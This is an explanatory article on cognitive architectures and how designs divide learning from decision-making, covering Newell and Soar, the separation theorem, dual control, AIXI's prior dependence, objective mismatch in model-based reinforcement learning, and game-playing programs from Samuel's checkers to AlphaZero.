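# Cognitive architectures for artificial agents: how they divide learning from decision-making

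## What a cognitive architecture is and why its parts are divided

A cognitive architecture is a proposal for what the fixed parts of a general-purpose agent are and how they work together. An agent is any system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a software assistant. The architecture stays the same from one task to the next, but it stores knowledge of particular tasks, such as the floor plan of one building, and can change that knowledge.

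*Cognitive architectures* (Langley, Laird and Rogers, 2008) compares an architecture to a building, whose foundation, roof and rooms are permanent while the furniture can move. In this account, an architecture typically specifies the agent's short-term and long-term memories, the form of the items in those memories, and the processes that operate on them. Some of these processes use the stored items to produce behaviour, and others alter the items through learning. A standard definition of the term therefore already distinguishes learning from decision-making, but researchers disagree about how far to separate the two in an actual machine.

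A learning component changes the agent's stored knowledge, rules or numerical settings in response to experience or data. A decision component uses the agent's current knowledge to select the next action or plan. Either can be a module, meaning a part with its own job that exchanges information with other parts only through a defined interface.

### Newell's case for studying the whole system

The idea grew out of a complaint about experimental psychology. In *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win*, Allen Newell (1973) commented on a set of symposium papers. He admired them but feared they would never combine into a larger theory. He listed 59 phenomena then under study and 24 either-or questions that drove the experiments, such as whether mental processing is serial or parallel. He compared this approach to a game of twenty questions and argued that the answers never settled anything.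 One of his examples was that people who hear different items in each ear at the same time find it easier to report everything from one ear and then the other than to report the items in pairs. Hundreds of papers had tried to explain this, and Newell expected more to follow the latest one.

Newell thought the theories left out what programmers call the control structure, which determines which operation runs next and under what conditions. A programming language has basic operations such as addition, but a list of them isn't enough to determine what a program will do. Newell's example was a 1968 model of human memory by Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin, which described the memory stores precisely but needed a new, ad hoc account of control for every task. If a theory leaves control unspecified, a researcher can always suggest another way the subject might have done the experiment. In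 today's terms, Newell was objecting to theories of memory that had no decision component.

Newell proposed three remedies. Psychologists could build complete models that carry out the experimental task, organise many studies around one complex task such as chess, or build a single program that performs many small tasks and takes in the instructions for each. The last is closest to what researchers now mean by a cognitive architecture. Newell knew of only one existing model of human control, the production system. It consists of if-then rules, called production rules, that fire when their conditions match the contents of working memory, the short-term store of what the agent is attending to now.

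Newell extended the argument in his 1990 book *Unified Theories of Cognition*, where he wrote, "It is one mind that minds them all" (reproduced in ICCM's conference retrospective, *Unified Theories of Cognition*). He accepted that the mind may have modules, but wanted a theory to explain what each part is for and why it exists. According to *Précis of Unified theories of cognition* (Newell, 1992), the book makes its case by applying one rule-based architecture, Soar, to tasks ranging from typing to logic puzzles. The book offers Soar as one example among several possible candidates.

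*Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition* (1995) argues that Newell had not dealt with the difficulties that beset psychology's grand theories of the 1930s. It also raises the problem of irrelevant specification, which is that a working program has to settle thousands of details, many of them unrelated to the theory it is supposed to test. The paper still allows that unified theories are possible.

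The word "architecture" comes from computing. Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989), in *Symbolic architectures for cognition*, define it as the "fixed system of mechanisms that underlies and produces cognitive behavior". The architecture corresponds to a computer's hardware, and the agent's knowledge to the programs and data. They add that a perfect architecture would be invisible, because an observer could predict everything the agent did from its goals, knowledge and task. Real architectures are visible in slow responses, memory errors and slips of the tongue.

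### Expert systems and groups of agents

An expert system performs skillfully in a narrow area, such as diagnosing one class of disease. Langley and colleagues regard cognitive architectures as in some ways the opposite of expert systems, since an architecture has to support many tasks with the same machinery.

The other alternative is a collection of independent agents. Each is a program with its own memory and its own way of representing the world, and the programs send each other messages. Such a collection can cover many abilities, but it places few constraints on how each program works, fewer than an architecture does. According to Langley (2017), in *Progress and Challenges in Research on Cognitive Architectures*, most cognitive architectures have distinct modules, but the modules usually read and change the same memories and representations. Langley adds that many frameworks called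 cognitive architectures do not meet this standard.

The term "cognitive architecture" is commonly used more loosely. John Laird, one of Soar's creators, excludes toolkits for building agents, but published surveys include some of them. The looser sense is more useful for comparing how designs treat learning and decision-making, because strictly requiring shared memory would exclude many robots and neural-network systems whose modules exchange only a narrow stream of signals.

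### Two toolkits

Builders of these systems use two sets of techniques, symbolic AI and machine learning. Symbolic AI stores explicit facts and rules and reaches conclusions by applying the rules or searching through possible sequences of steps. A program might store the fact that a corridor connects the lobby to the lift, and a rule to take a detour when a door is locked. Machine learning adjusts numbers to fit data. In a neural network these numbers are called weights, and training on many labelled photographs can set them so that the network recognises a door.

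Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2018) note in *40 years of cognitive architectures* that a symbolic system takes a lot of work to fill with knowledge but is fully functional once that work is done. Symbolic systems excel at planning but cope less well with perception and changing surroundings. Neural systems adapt better, but they need training before they do anything useful, their knowledge is hard to inspect, and new learning can damage what they learned before.

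Symbolic methods and neural networks can each be used for both learning and deciding. A symbolic program can learn by adding rules, for example, and a neural network can choose actions.

### A robot with a parcel

For example, a wheeled robot might have to deliver a parcel to an office on the third floor of a building it has never entered. Its designers define a reward, a number that scores events as good or bad. In this case, the reward is minus one for every minute before delivery. Reinforcement learning means using rewards to learn which actions lead to good outcomes over time.

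A policy maps the agent's current state to an action. One part of a policy might be "In the lobby, go to the lift." A value function estimates the total future reward expected from a state. If the third-floor lift hall is usually two minutes from the office, its value is −2. A world model, called a transition model in reinforcement learning, predicts what will follow from an action.

With a world model and a value function, the robot can score each action *a* available in its current state *s*:

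score(*s*, *a*) = Σ *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × [*r* + *V*(*s′*)]

The sum runs over the possible next states *s′*. *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the probability the world model assigns to each one, *r* is the reward collected on the way, and *V*(*s′*) is the value of arriving there. Many systems also multiply later rewards by a factor slightly below one so that they count for less, but this example omits that factor.

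In the lobby, the robot can take the lift or a long ramp. In the model, the lift journey is equally likely to take one minute or seven, an average of four. The lift hall upstairs has a value of −2, so the lift scores −6. The ramp always takes three minutes but leads to the far end of the floor, where the value is −5, so it scores −8 and the robot takes the lift.

After a week of deliveries, the robot has recorded that the lift is quick only one time in ten. The average journey is now 6.4 minutes and the lift's score falls to −8.4, so the robot takes the ramp. The decision component ran the same calculation both times, but the choice changed because the learning component had changed the odds in the model.

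Comparing possible futures in this way just before acting is decision-time planning. Background planning uses the model between decisions. For example, the robot could simulate thousands of deliveries overnight and adjust its policy. The next morning, it would follow that policy straight to the ramp without comparing routes. Background planning is a form of learning under the definitions above because it changes what the agent has stored, even though it resembles deliberation.

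The psychological terms System 1 (fast, automatic responses) and System 2 (slow, deliberate reasoning) often appear in discussions of cognitive architectures. A stored policy resembles System 1, and planning at decision time resembles System 2. The comparison is loose and can mislead, because both terms describe ways of reaching a decision and neither corresponds to a learning component. Learning can affect both systems, since a person can learn a habit or learn to reason better.

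Designers separate the parts partly because learning and deciding can take very different amounts of time. The robot may have a second to choose a direction at a junction, while refitting its world model to a week of records could take hours. Newell and colleagues' ten requirements for a human-like architecture include both operating in real time and learning continuously from the environment. Separation also allows reuse, since a model of the building works for any parcel and any office, whereas a policy for reaching one office is of little use for reaching another. And when the robot takes a bad route, an engineer can check whether the model predicted poorly or the planner chose poorly.

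However, an error in the learned model can lead directly to a bad action. For example, a planner that relies on the model will choose a slow route if the model wrongly predicts that it is the fastest.

### Four questions for any design

The same four questions apply to a chess program and to a humanoid robot, and the answers make the two comparable.

- What does the agent learn? The parcel robot learns the odds in its world model, and it could also learn its values or its policy.
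- What makes the decision? In the lobby, a planner scores the two routes and takes the higher score.
- What passes between the two? The planner receives probabilities and values. In return, the learning component receives a record of how long each journey took.
- When does learning happen? The robot could update its model after every trip, every night, or only before it leaves the factory.

Learning can be separated from decision-making in two ways that are easy to confuse. An architecture can assign them to different components, which may work at the same time. Engineers can also separate them in time, by training a system first and then running it unchanged.

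A system can separate learning from decision-making in time without having a separate component for each. Suppose engineers build the parcel robot's controller as a single neural network that turns camera images into wheel movements. They train it end to end, which means adjusting the whole network at once to improve its final output, without separate targets for its parts. They then freeze the weights and ship the robot without the training software that did the learning, so the finished controller contains no learning component.

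Agents that combine parts that learn during use with parts that don't are now common. A language agent is a language model placed in a loop that gives it memory, tools and repeated opportunities to act. The harness is the software around the model that supplies context, runs the tools and controls the loop. In many language agents, the model's weights stay fixed during use while the notes in the agent's memory change.

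Langley recounts that the first production systems worked from a fixed knowledge base and did not learn. Researchers then used them to model successive stages in children's development, which led to systems that added or modified rules from experience. Laird now treats change through development as part of what separates a cognitive architecture from other software. By that test, a frozen controller with no lasting memory would not count as a cognitive architecture.

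### The research communities

Psychology led the field from the 1970s. Its best-known architectures are ACT-R, which has been in continuous development since the late 1970s, and Soar, since the early 1980s. Their users compared the reaction times and errors of their models with those of people, and also built practical systems, including school tutoring software and simulated fighter pilots for military training.

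The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began the first phase of its Biologically-Inspired Cognitive Architectures (BICA) programme in October 2005, with teams from universities and companies. The programme sought theories and designs based on psychology and neurobiology, with working computer models to follow in a later phase, according to an announcement forwarded to a mailing list (Allbright, 2005, *DARPA Biologically-Inspired Cognitive Architectures Program*). One team, described in George Mason University's *BICA Project*, planned to integrate symbolic and neural components from the outset.

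Participants disagreed about how much to expect from the programme. In Neurology Reviews' *Artificial Intelligence Merges With Neuroscience*, the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly says the long-term goal is to solve "the artificial intelligence problem". David Gunning, who managed the programme, told the same publication that DARPA wanted more capable systems for specific applications, not general systems that think like humans. Route Fifty's *No robot left behind?* (2007) reported that the research could progress to a public contest between rival brainlike systems. The BICA Society, whose website hosts a comparative table of architectures, still uses the programme's name.

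A conference series on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the breadth of human abilities, began in 2008 and became another venue for work on cognitive architectures. The first meeting's proceedings included a survey of 17 architectures, according to a reading list from the University of Bremen (2021). A later survey by Kotseruba and Tsotsos, published online in 2018 and in a journal issue in 2020, covers 84, according to the same list.

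Kotseruba and Tsotsos estimate that there are around three hundred cognitive architectures. They began with a list of 195 names from 17 sources, including earlier surveys and online catalogues. To stay on the list, a project had to describe itself as a cognitive, robotic or agent architecture and have a working implementation. It also needed mechanisms for perception, attention, action selection, memory and learning, several peer-reviewed papers, and at least one practical application beyond a simple demonstration. Kotseruba and Tsotsos relaxed some of these conditions for the newest projects.

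They counted 49 of the 84 as active. The test was generous, since one publication in 2017 was enough, and where they found no recent paper they also considered updates to a project's website or code. The figure may be slightly out of date even for 2017, because the preprint *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2016) gives the same count with 2016 as the reference year.

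The survey classifies 48 of the architectures as hybrids of symbolic and other methods, 22 as symbolic, and 14 as "emergent", which includes neural networks. These labels are partly a matter of judgement, since only 34 of the 84 projects had labelled themselves and earlier surveys disagreed on how to classify even Soar and ACT-R.

The survey left out the deep-learning work of companies such as Google DeepMind and Facebook because Kotseruba and Tsotsos thought it solved particular practical problems without amounting to a unified framework. They still expected deep learning to play an important role in future architectures. From 2022, some deep-learning researchers began working on cognitive architectures too. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed an agent made of six modules, and developers of language agents soon began to borrow terms such as working memory from the production-system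 literature.

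## AIXI and control theory: when prediction can be separated from choice

Control theory is the branch of engineering that deals with steering machines and processes. One of its central results, the separation theorem, describes a case in which an agent can be divided into two parts without performing worse. Suppose the parcel robot has to keep to the middle of a corridor using a noisy distance sensor. One component estimates the robot's position and another chooses how to steer. Under the theorem's conditions, no design that combines the two tasks can perform better on average.

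### The separation theorem

Control engineers write *x* for the state, *u* for the action and *y* for the measurement. The theorem applies to a linear system:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *A* *x*ₜ + *B* *u*ₜ + *w*ₜ

*y*ₜ = *C* *x*ₜ + *z*ₜ

The matrix *A* describes how the state changes by itself, *B* how the action changes it, and *C* what the sensors measure. The terms *w* and *z* are random noise. The aim is to minimise the expected total cost over *n* steps, where a prime marks a transposed vector or matrix:

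*J* = E[ *x*ₙ′ *Q*ₙ *x*ₙ + Σₜ ( *x*ₜ′ *Q* *x*ₜ + *u*ₜ′ *R* *u*ₜ ) ]

*Q* sets the price of being away from the target, which is state zero, and *R* sets the price of effort. Sattar, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations*, give the solution in a form where each action depends on the measurements up to the previous step. The estimator is a Kalman filter, which predicts the next state and corrects the prediction using the gap between the actual and expected measurements:

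*x̂*ₜ₊₁ = *A* *x̂*ₜ + *B* *u*ₜ + *G*ₜ ( *y*ₜ − *C* *x̂*ₜ )

*G*ₜ = *A* *S*ₜ *C*′ ( *C* *S*ₜ *C*′ + *Z* )⁻¹

*S*ₜ₊₁ = *A* *S*ₜ *A*′ − *G*ₜ *C* *S*ₜ *A*′ + *W*

Here *x̂* is the estimate, *S* is the covariance of its error, and *W* and *Z* are the covariances of the two kinds of noise. The controller multiplies the estimate by a matrix that the designer can compute in advance, working backwards from *K*ₙ = *Q*ₙ:

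*u*ₜ = −*F*ₜ *x̂*ₜ

*F*ₜ = ( *B*′ *K*ₜ₊₁ *B* + *R* )⁻¹ *B*′ *K*ₜ₊₁ *A*

*K*ₜ = *A*′ *K*ₜ₊₁ *A* − *A*′ *K*ₜ₊₁ *B* *F*ₜ + *Q*

The costs *Q* and *R* do not appear in the filter's equations, and the noise covariances *W* and *Z* do not appear in the controller's. One engineer can therefore design the filter without knowing the task, while another designs the controller without knowing how good the sensors are. The filter has to pass only the estimate *x̂* to the controller.

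A small example shows why the robot needs only the estimate to choose its action. Suppose it has one correction left and its estimated position is 10 centimetres to the left of the centre line. It aims to minimise the expected value of the square of its final offset plus the square of the correction *u*. If the estimate's error has variance *S*, this expected value is (10 + *u*)² + *S* + *u*². The best correction is 5 centimetres to the right whatever the value of *S*, because uncertainty adds the same amount for every action. Engineers use the term certainty equivalence for acting as if the estimate were exact.

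The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The system and its measurements are linear, and the designer knows *A*, *B* and *C*.
- The noise and the uncertainty about the starting state are Gaussian (they follow the bell curve), with known covariances, and the noise is independent from one step to the next.
- The cost is quadratic. If the only cost came from hitting a wall, a robot with a less certain position should keep further away from it, and the estimate alone would not be enough.
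- Actions do not change how informative the measurements are.

The Gaussian assumption can be relaxed. Georgiou and Lindquist (2011), in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux*, prove a version of the principle for linear systems in continuous time that also allows noise with sudden jumps. With such noise, the estimator must supply the true conditional mean of the state, which a Kalman filter may not give. They also found that early proofs often relied on the unproven assumption that the control law does not affect the estimation error. This needs proof in continuous time because a nonlinear controller might in principle extract extra information from the data.

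The Kalman filter is a learning component only in a limited sense. It updates a stored estimate of the robot's position, but it never revises *A*, *B* or *C*.

### When actions also gather information

Sattar and colleagues show that the theorem fails if one assumption is changed so that the action affects the measurement as well as the state, as when a robot has to move an object to find out how heavy it is. The measurement matrix becomes *C*₀ + *u* *C*₁ for a single action *u*. If *C*₀ and the initial estimate are both zero, the standard controller outputs zero. The sensor then returns only noise, so the estimate stays at zero and the controller keeps outputting zero, whatever the true state. In a two-step example, they show that the standard action can be a local maximum of the cost. The standard controller can still be optimal when its chosen action is far from the one that makes the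 sensor return only noise.

The Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum introduced the term dual control in 1960 for problems in which actions both steer a system and reveal how it works. Reinforcement learning researchers call the conflict between these two aims the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) distinguishes dual control from ordinary adaptive control, which uses only past observations. A dual controller also takes future observations into account.

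For example, suppose an agent chooses between two options in each of ten rounds. The safe option pays 0.5 a round. The unknown option either pays 1 every round, with probability 0.4, or pays 0 every round. Its expected payoff is 0.4 a round, so an agent that treats this estimate as exact chooses the safe option ten times and earns 5. It never learns whether the unknown option is better, because choosing the safe option provides no information about the unknown one.

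An agent that tries the unknown option once can then choose correctly for the remaining nine rounds. With probability 0.4 it earns 1 ten times, for a total of 10. With probability 0.6 it earns 0 and then 0.5 nine times, for a total of 4.5. The average is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4.5 = 6.7. Trying the unknown option lowers the expected reward by 0.1 in the first round, since 0.4 is less than 0.5, but the information raises it by 0.2 in each of the other nine. The trial therefore increases the expected total whenever there are at least two rounds. With ten rounds, it would do so even if the chance of success were only one in ten.

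The mistake occurs because the estimator passes on only the average payoff. Suppose the unknown option instead paid 1 or 0 at random, with a 0.4 chance of paying 1 each round. The average would still be 0.4, but trying the option once would reveal nothing useful, and the safe option would be best throughout. A planner that receives only the average cannot distinguish this case from the original one.

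The remedy is to pass on a belief, meaning a probability for every possibility, together with the rule for updating it. If *b* is the probability that the unknown option pays and *n* is the number of rounds left, the planner compares

0.5 *n*  with  *b* *n* + (1 − *b*) × 0.5 (*n* − 1)

The last term includes the agent's change of mind after a disappointing trial, so the planner must simulate the learning component as well as the world. *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025) states that the separation holds for a broad class of problems if the estimator supplies the whole conditional distribution of the state given the observations so far. If the agent does not know how the system works, the unknown parameters can be included in that state.

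Giving a decision component separate facts without the connections between them can be worse than giving it nothing. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (Xu, 2026) gives the example of a driver deciding whether to move into the left lane. A truck ahead brakes, perhaps because a car hidden behind it is cutting in. The chance of a cut-in is 15% overall but 60% when the truck brakes. When the truck is braking, a safe lane change has a loss of −1 and a collision has a loss of 1. A decision component that sees the braking but still uses the 15% figure therefore expects a loss of −0.7 and changes lanes, when the true expected loss is 0.2. Staying in lane has a loss of 0, so this driver would have done better without seeing the truck.

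Planning over beliefs takes a lot of computation because the number of possible future beliefs grows very quickly. *A continuous time formulation of stochastic dual control* (2020) notes that researchers have called the optimal dual controller "impossible" to calculate for real processes. Practical methods usually approximate it, for instance by adding a hand-designed reward for gathering information.

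Exact solutions exist for some simple systems. Rantzer (2026), in *Minimax optimal dual control*, derives one for a linear system with a single input whose effect is initially unknown. This solution minimises worst-case rather than average cost. The controller adds a random component to its actions while it has too little data, and becomes an ordinary certainty-equivalence controller once it has enough. *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems* (2025) gives an explicit optimal cost for another class of systems, in which it is initially unknown whether pushing moves the state forwards or backwards. In both cases the optimal policy includes exploration.

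### AIXI, an ideal agent in two parts

*Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2000) applied planning over beliefs to the most general case Hutter could define. His agent, now known as AIXI, starts out knowing only that some computer program could generate its environment. One part of it predicts what the environment will do, and the other plans.

At each step *k* the agent takes an action *a*ₖ and receives a percept *e*ₖ, which consists of an observation and a reward *r*ₖ. The predictor assigns a probability to any sequence of percepts, given the actions:

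*ξ*( *e*₁…*e*ₖ | *a*₁…*a*ₖ ) = Σ 2^(−length of *q*)

The sum runs over every program *q* that outputs exactly these percepts when it receives these actions. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so if a 10-bit program and a 12-bit program both fit everything seen so far, the shorter one counts four times as much. AIXI learns only by dropping programs from the sum when a new percept arrives and they predicted something else. The remaining programs keep their relative weights.

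The planner chooses the action

*a*ₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ ( *r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ ) × *ξ*( *e*ₖ…*e*ₘ | history, *a*ₖ…*a*ₘ )

Here *m* is the last step of the agent's life, and "arg max" means the action that gives the highest value. Each maximum is over the agent's possible actions at one step, and each sum is over the percepts that might follow. The calculation works backwards, first finding the best final action for every possible history, then the best action at the step before, and so on to the present.

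The alternating order lets each later action depend on what the agent has seen by then. In the ten-round example, suppose programs in which the unknown option always pays have 0.4 of the total weight, and programs in which it never pays have the other 0.6. If the first trial pays nothing, the programs that predicted a payment are ruled out, and the safe option is the best choice from then on. The formula therefore gives the trial its full value of 6.7, with no separate bonus for exploring.

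AIXI can separate prediction from planning because its planner uses the whole mixture of environments, *ξ*, and accounts for how that mixture will change. A planner that used only the shortest matching program would act on a best guess. Using the whole mixture requires a very wide interface between prediction and planning, because the planner needs the value of *ξ* for every possible future.

Hutter showed that the predictor learns quickly by one measure. If a computable environment μ generates the percepts, the total expected squared prediction error over the agent's whole life is less than ln 2 × *K*(μ) plus a constant, where *K*(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ. This bound covers only predictions for the actions the agent takes. Hutter acknowledged that predictions for other actions need not converge, but still expected AIXI to be optimal in a universal sense.

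No computer can run AIXI. Some programs run forever without producing any further output, and no general procedure can identify all of them, so nobody can compute the sum exactly. Hutter also described a version restricted to programs of at most *l* bits and *t* computing steps, which he argued is superior to any other agent with the same limits. Its computing time is of the order of *t* × 2^*l*, and 2^*l* is about 10³⁰ when *l* is 100.

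### How AIXI depends on its prior

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. In AIXI, a universal Turing machine serves as that language, and the choice of machine fixes the prior, the weight each environment starts with. Hutter wrote in 2000 that AIXI depended only "slightly" on this choice, but in 2015 he and Jan Leike showed that the dependence can be drastic.

Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that, for prediction alone, changing the universal Turing machine changes the bound on the number of errors only by a constant. They prove that AIXI can have no comparable guarantee. One of their constructions, the "dogmatic prior", can make AIXI follow almost any fixed policy, including a very poor one.

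A prior can lock AIXI into a chosen policy if it gives enough weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy and gives zero reward forever after any deviation. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and this environment has about 99% of the prior's weight. Deviating is then worth at most about 0.01, because the remaining environments hold only 1% of the weight. If the policy earns more than that, AIXI keeps following it. No evidence corrects the mistake, because the punishing environment makes the same predictions as the rest of the mixture until the agent deviates. In a task that rewards correct guesses of bits, AIXI could keep getting only one in three right, when random guessing would average one in two.

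This undermined existing claims that AIXI is optimal. One claim was that no other policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter prove that the same is true of every policy, so this property doesn't set AIXI apart. They conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence that depends on the choice of universal Turing machine.

These priors may seem contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that the machines behind them are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Requiring that a machine have a short translation into some reference machine doesn't solve this, because someone must still choose the reference machine. The problem does disappear in some restricted settings. For instance, the Bayes-optimal policy converges to the best one when the agent can always recover from its mistakes and its planning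 horizon keeps growing.

The failure comes from a bad prior, not from dividing the agent in two. The planner chooses correctly given its beliefs and the predictor updates correctly given the data, but the prior leads to actions that never produce the data needed to correct it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that extra exploration can help, for example through Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts as if it were the true one. But Leike and Hutter point out that one agent with a guarantee of eventual good performance must take actions that, by its own estimates, are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

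### Learned models and objective mismatch

Practical agents cannot consider every computable environment. Many instead learn a single approximate world model, often a neural network, and give it to a planner. The model is usually trained by maximum likelihood, which adjusts it to make the recorded data as probable as possible, regardless of how the planner will use it.

After the parcel robot's week of deliveries, the lift scores −8.4 and the ramp −8, so the ramp is better. A model that underestimates the lift journey by half a minute gives the lift a score of −7.9, so the robot wrongly takes the lift. A model that overestimates the journey by three minutes is much less accurate, but the robot still correctly takes the ramp.

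Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Training maximises the log-likelihood of the recorded transitions, Σ log *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), while the controller maximises expected total reward. They traced this separation to system identification, in which engineers fit a model of a machine before deciding how to use it. That approach assumes plentiful data covering everything the machine might do, but a reinforcement learning agent usually has limited data, concentrated around the routes it has tried.

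"Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning" reports on 1,000 trained models of cart-pole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, and 2,400 of the half cheetah, a simulated running robot. Controllers tended to earn more reward when they used models that assigned higher likelihood to data from expert behaviour. Reward showed no clear relationship with likelihood on data covering the full range of states.

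In another test, they took a cart-pole model that earned a reward of 176 and searched for small changes to its last layer, which held about 1% of its parameters, that would make the controller perform worse. The reward fell to 98 while the model's likelihood slightly improved. The test shows that a good likelihood score cannot rule out such failures, but because it was a deliberate attack on a simple task, it does not show how often they arise in ordinary training.

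Lambert and colleagues also tried giving more weight to errors near the best known trajectory. The robot would then learn more about the corridors on its route than about those it never visits. This improved performance with small datasets, but someone must already know a good trajectory.

### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose training a model only on what matters for the planner's calculations. For a policy π and a value function *v*, the planner repeatedly computes a quantity called a Bellman update:

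*T*π*v*(*s*) = E[ *r* + γ *v*(*s′*) ]

This is the parcel robot's route score again, with the policy choosing the action and γ discounting later rewards. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and value functions if they produce the same updates for all of them. Training then minimises the differences between the model's updates and those from the real environment.

In the first version of the lift example, the lift journey took one minute or seven with equal probability, and travel from the lift hall took two more minutes. A simpler model in which the lift journey always takes four minutes gives the same score of −6, so the two models are equivalent for minimising average delivery time. They are not equivalent if the parcel must arrive within eight minutes, because the real robot would miss that deadline half the time, while the simpler model predicts that it will always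 arrive in six.

Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of equivalent models shrinks as the number of policies and value functions grows, until only the true model is left. In a world with 100 states and four actions, a full table of transition probabilities has 39,600 independent entries. Requiring correct updates for ten independent value functions under every policy still leaves up to 36,000 dimensions in which the table can vary. Grimm and colleagues also prove that maximum likelihood can fail to find an equivalent model even when one is available, because it devotes some of the model's limited capacity to details the planner never uses.

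Grimm and colleagues ran experiments on cart-pole and two small grid-based tasks. They collected data with random actions, trained models by each method, learned a policy from each model and tested it in the real environment. Value-equivalent models generally led to better policies, especially when the models had little capacity. They also interpret several earlier systems, including DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, as applications of the value-equivalence principle.

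Value-aware model learning, which Amir-massoud Farahmand and colleagues introduced in 2017, is a close predecessor of this idea. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarises its aim as a model that is wrong only in ways that do not matter for value. Later methods share this aim. According to *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (2026), some concentrate accuracy where it most affects improvements to the policy, and others scale prediction errors by how sharply the value function changes.

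These methods only partly separate learning from planning, because the learning component needs information about the planner's policies and values. A model trained for one purpose may also be unsafe to reuse for another. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) proposes making this dependence explicit with a "decision contract", which lists the policies, value functions and outcomes for which a model is supposed to be accurate.

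However, a better training objective cannot make up for missing experience. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) studies world models in the form of program code, written before the planner runs. One of them matched the true environment to within one part in a billion on every case tested, but a planner using it obtained almost none of the available reward. The code lacked a rule for a situation that the test data never included. Reweighting the errors would not have helped, because the sample contained no example of the rule. The paper recommends changing which situations the tests cover.

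## Game-playing programs: a learned evaluation joined to search

Programmers can write the rules of checkers or chess into a program, so the program does not have to learn a world model. But the rules do not specify how good a position is in the middle of a game. Since the 1950s, programmers have therefore combined a search, which uses the rules to look ahead, with a value function that the program learns.

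### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, estimated that exploring every path through a game of checkers would involve about 10⁴⁰ move choices, so his program looked only a few moves ahead. It scored the positions it reached with a weighted sum of features, such as how many more pieces it had than its opponent. It then used a procedure called minimax to work backwards to the current position, taking the highest score at each of its own turns and the lowest at each of its opponent's.

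Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, tested two ways for a checkers program to learn. In rote learning, the program saved the positions it met, along with the scores its search had given them. If a later search ended at a saved position, it used the saved score, which already took further moves into account. Two three-move searches could thus be combined to look six moves ahead. The program stored about 53,000 positions this way and improved most in openings and endings. It was slow to finish a won game, so Samuel slightly reduced a position's score for each move needed to reach it, which made a quick win score higher than a slow one.

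In learning by generalisation, the program changed the weights in its scoring function. It compared the score it gave the current position without searching with the score from the search. If the search score was higher, the program put more weight on the features that had counted in the position's favour. Two copies of the program played each other. One adjusted its weights after every move, while the other kept its weights fixed for the whole game. When the adjusting copy won, the other took over its weights. This version played the middle game well, and good amateurs called it "tricky but beatable".

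Samuel's checkers program could learn to play better than he did within 8 or 10 hours of machine playing time. But Samuel had supplied the list of features, and the program learned only how much weight to give each one. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) described a deeper search and a new scoring method that replaced the weighted sum. The program had improved greatly but still could not outplay masters.

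### TD-Gammon

Deep search is impractical in backgammon because each turn has 21 possible dice rolls, with about 20 legal moves for each. That gives several hundred possibilities per turn, compared with 30 to 40 in chess. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a program that relied mainly on its evaluation of positions, using a neural network to estimate each side's chances of an ordinary or a double win. To choose a move, TD-Gammon scored the position after every legal move and picked the move with the best score.

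The network learned by playing against itself. After each move, the program changed the weights *w* according to how much the estimate *Y* had shifted:

*w*ₜ₊₁ − *w*ₜ = α ( *Y*ₜ₊₁ − *Y*ₜ ) Σ λ^(*t*−*k*) ∇*Y*ₖ

The sum runs over all the positions so far, from *k* = 1 to *t*. The constant α sets the size of the change, and the gradient ∇*Y*ₖ gives the direction in which to change the weights to raise the estimate for position *k*. If White's estimated chance of winning goes from 50% to 60% in one move, the update raises the estimate for the earlier position. With λ at 0.7, the position before that one gets 70% as much correction, and the one before it gets 49%. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate.

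The first games between networks with random weights could last thousands of moves, compared with the usual 50 or 60 between people. After 200,000 games, a network given only the raw board position matched Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games. Adding that program's hand-designed features made TD-Gammon better than any previous backgammon program. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against top players. Version 2.0, which searched further ahead and had trained for much longer, lost 7 points over 38 games. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point. Training and search both increased after version 1.0, so these results do not show how much each contributed.

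TD-Gammon's separate evaluation was reused for a decision the program never practised, which was whether to offer to double the stakes. Tesauro added this ability after training by feeding the network's estimates into a formula from the 1970s. Robertie found minor errors in the program's doubling.

Learning in chess has to account for a deeper search, because the program chooses its move based on the position at the end of the line of play it expects. A position halfway through an exchange of pieces can have a misleading score. Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver therefore applied the learning rule to the final position in that expected line. The rating of their program, KnightCap, rose from 1650 to 2100 in 308 games on an internet server.

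### AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned a policy as well as a value function. Its neural network takes a position *s* and outputs a probability for each move, *p*, and an expected result, *v*. Monte Carlo tree search uses both outputs to build a tree of possible continuations one position at a time, concentrating on moves that the network rates highly.

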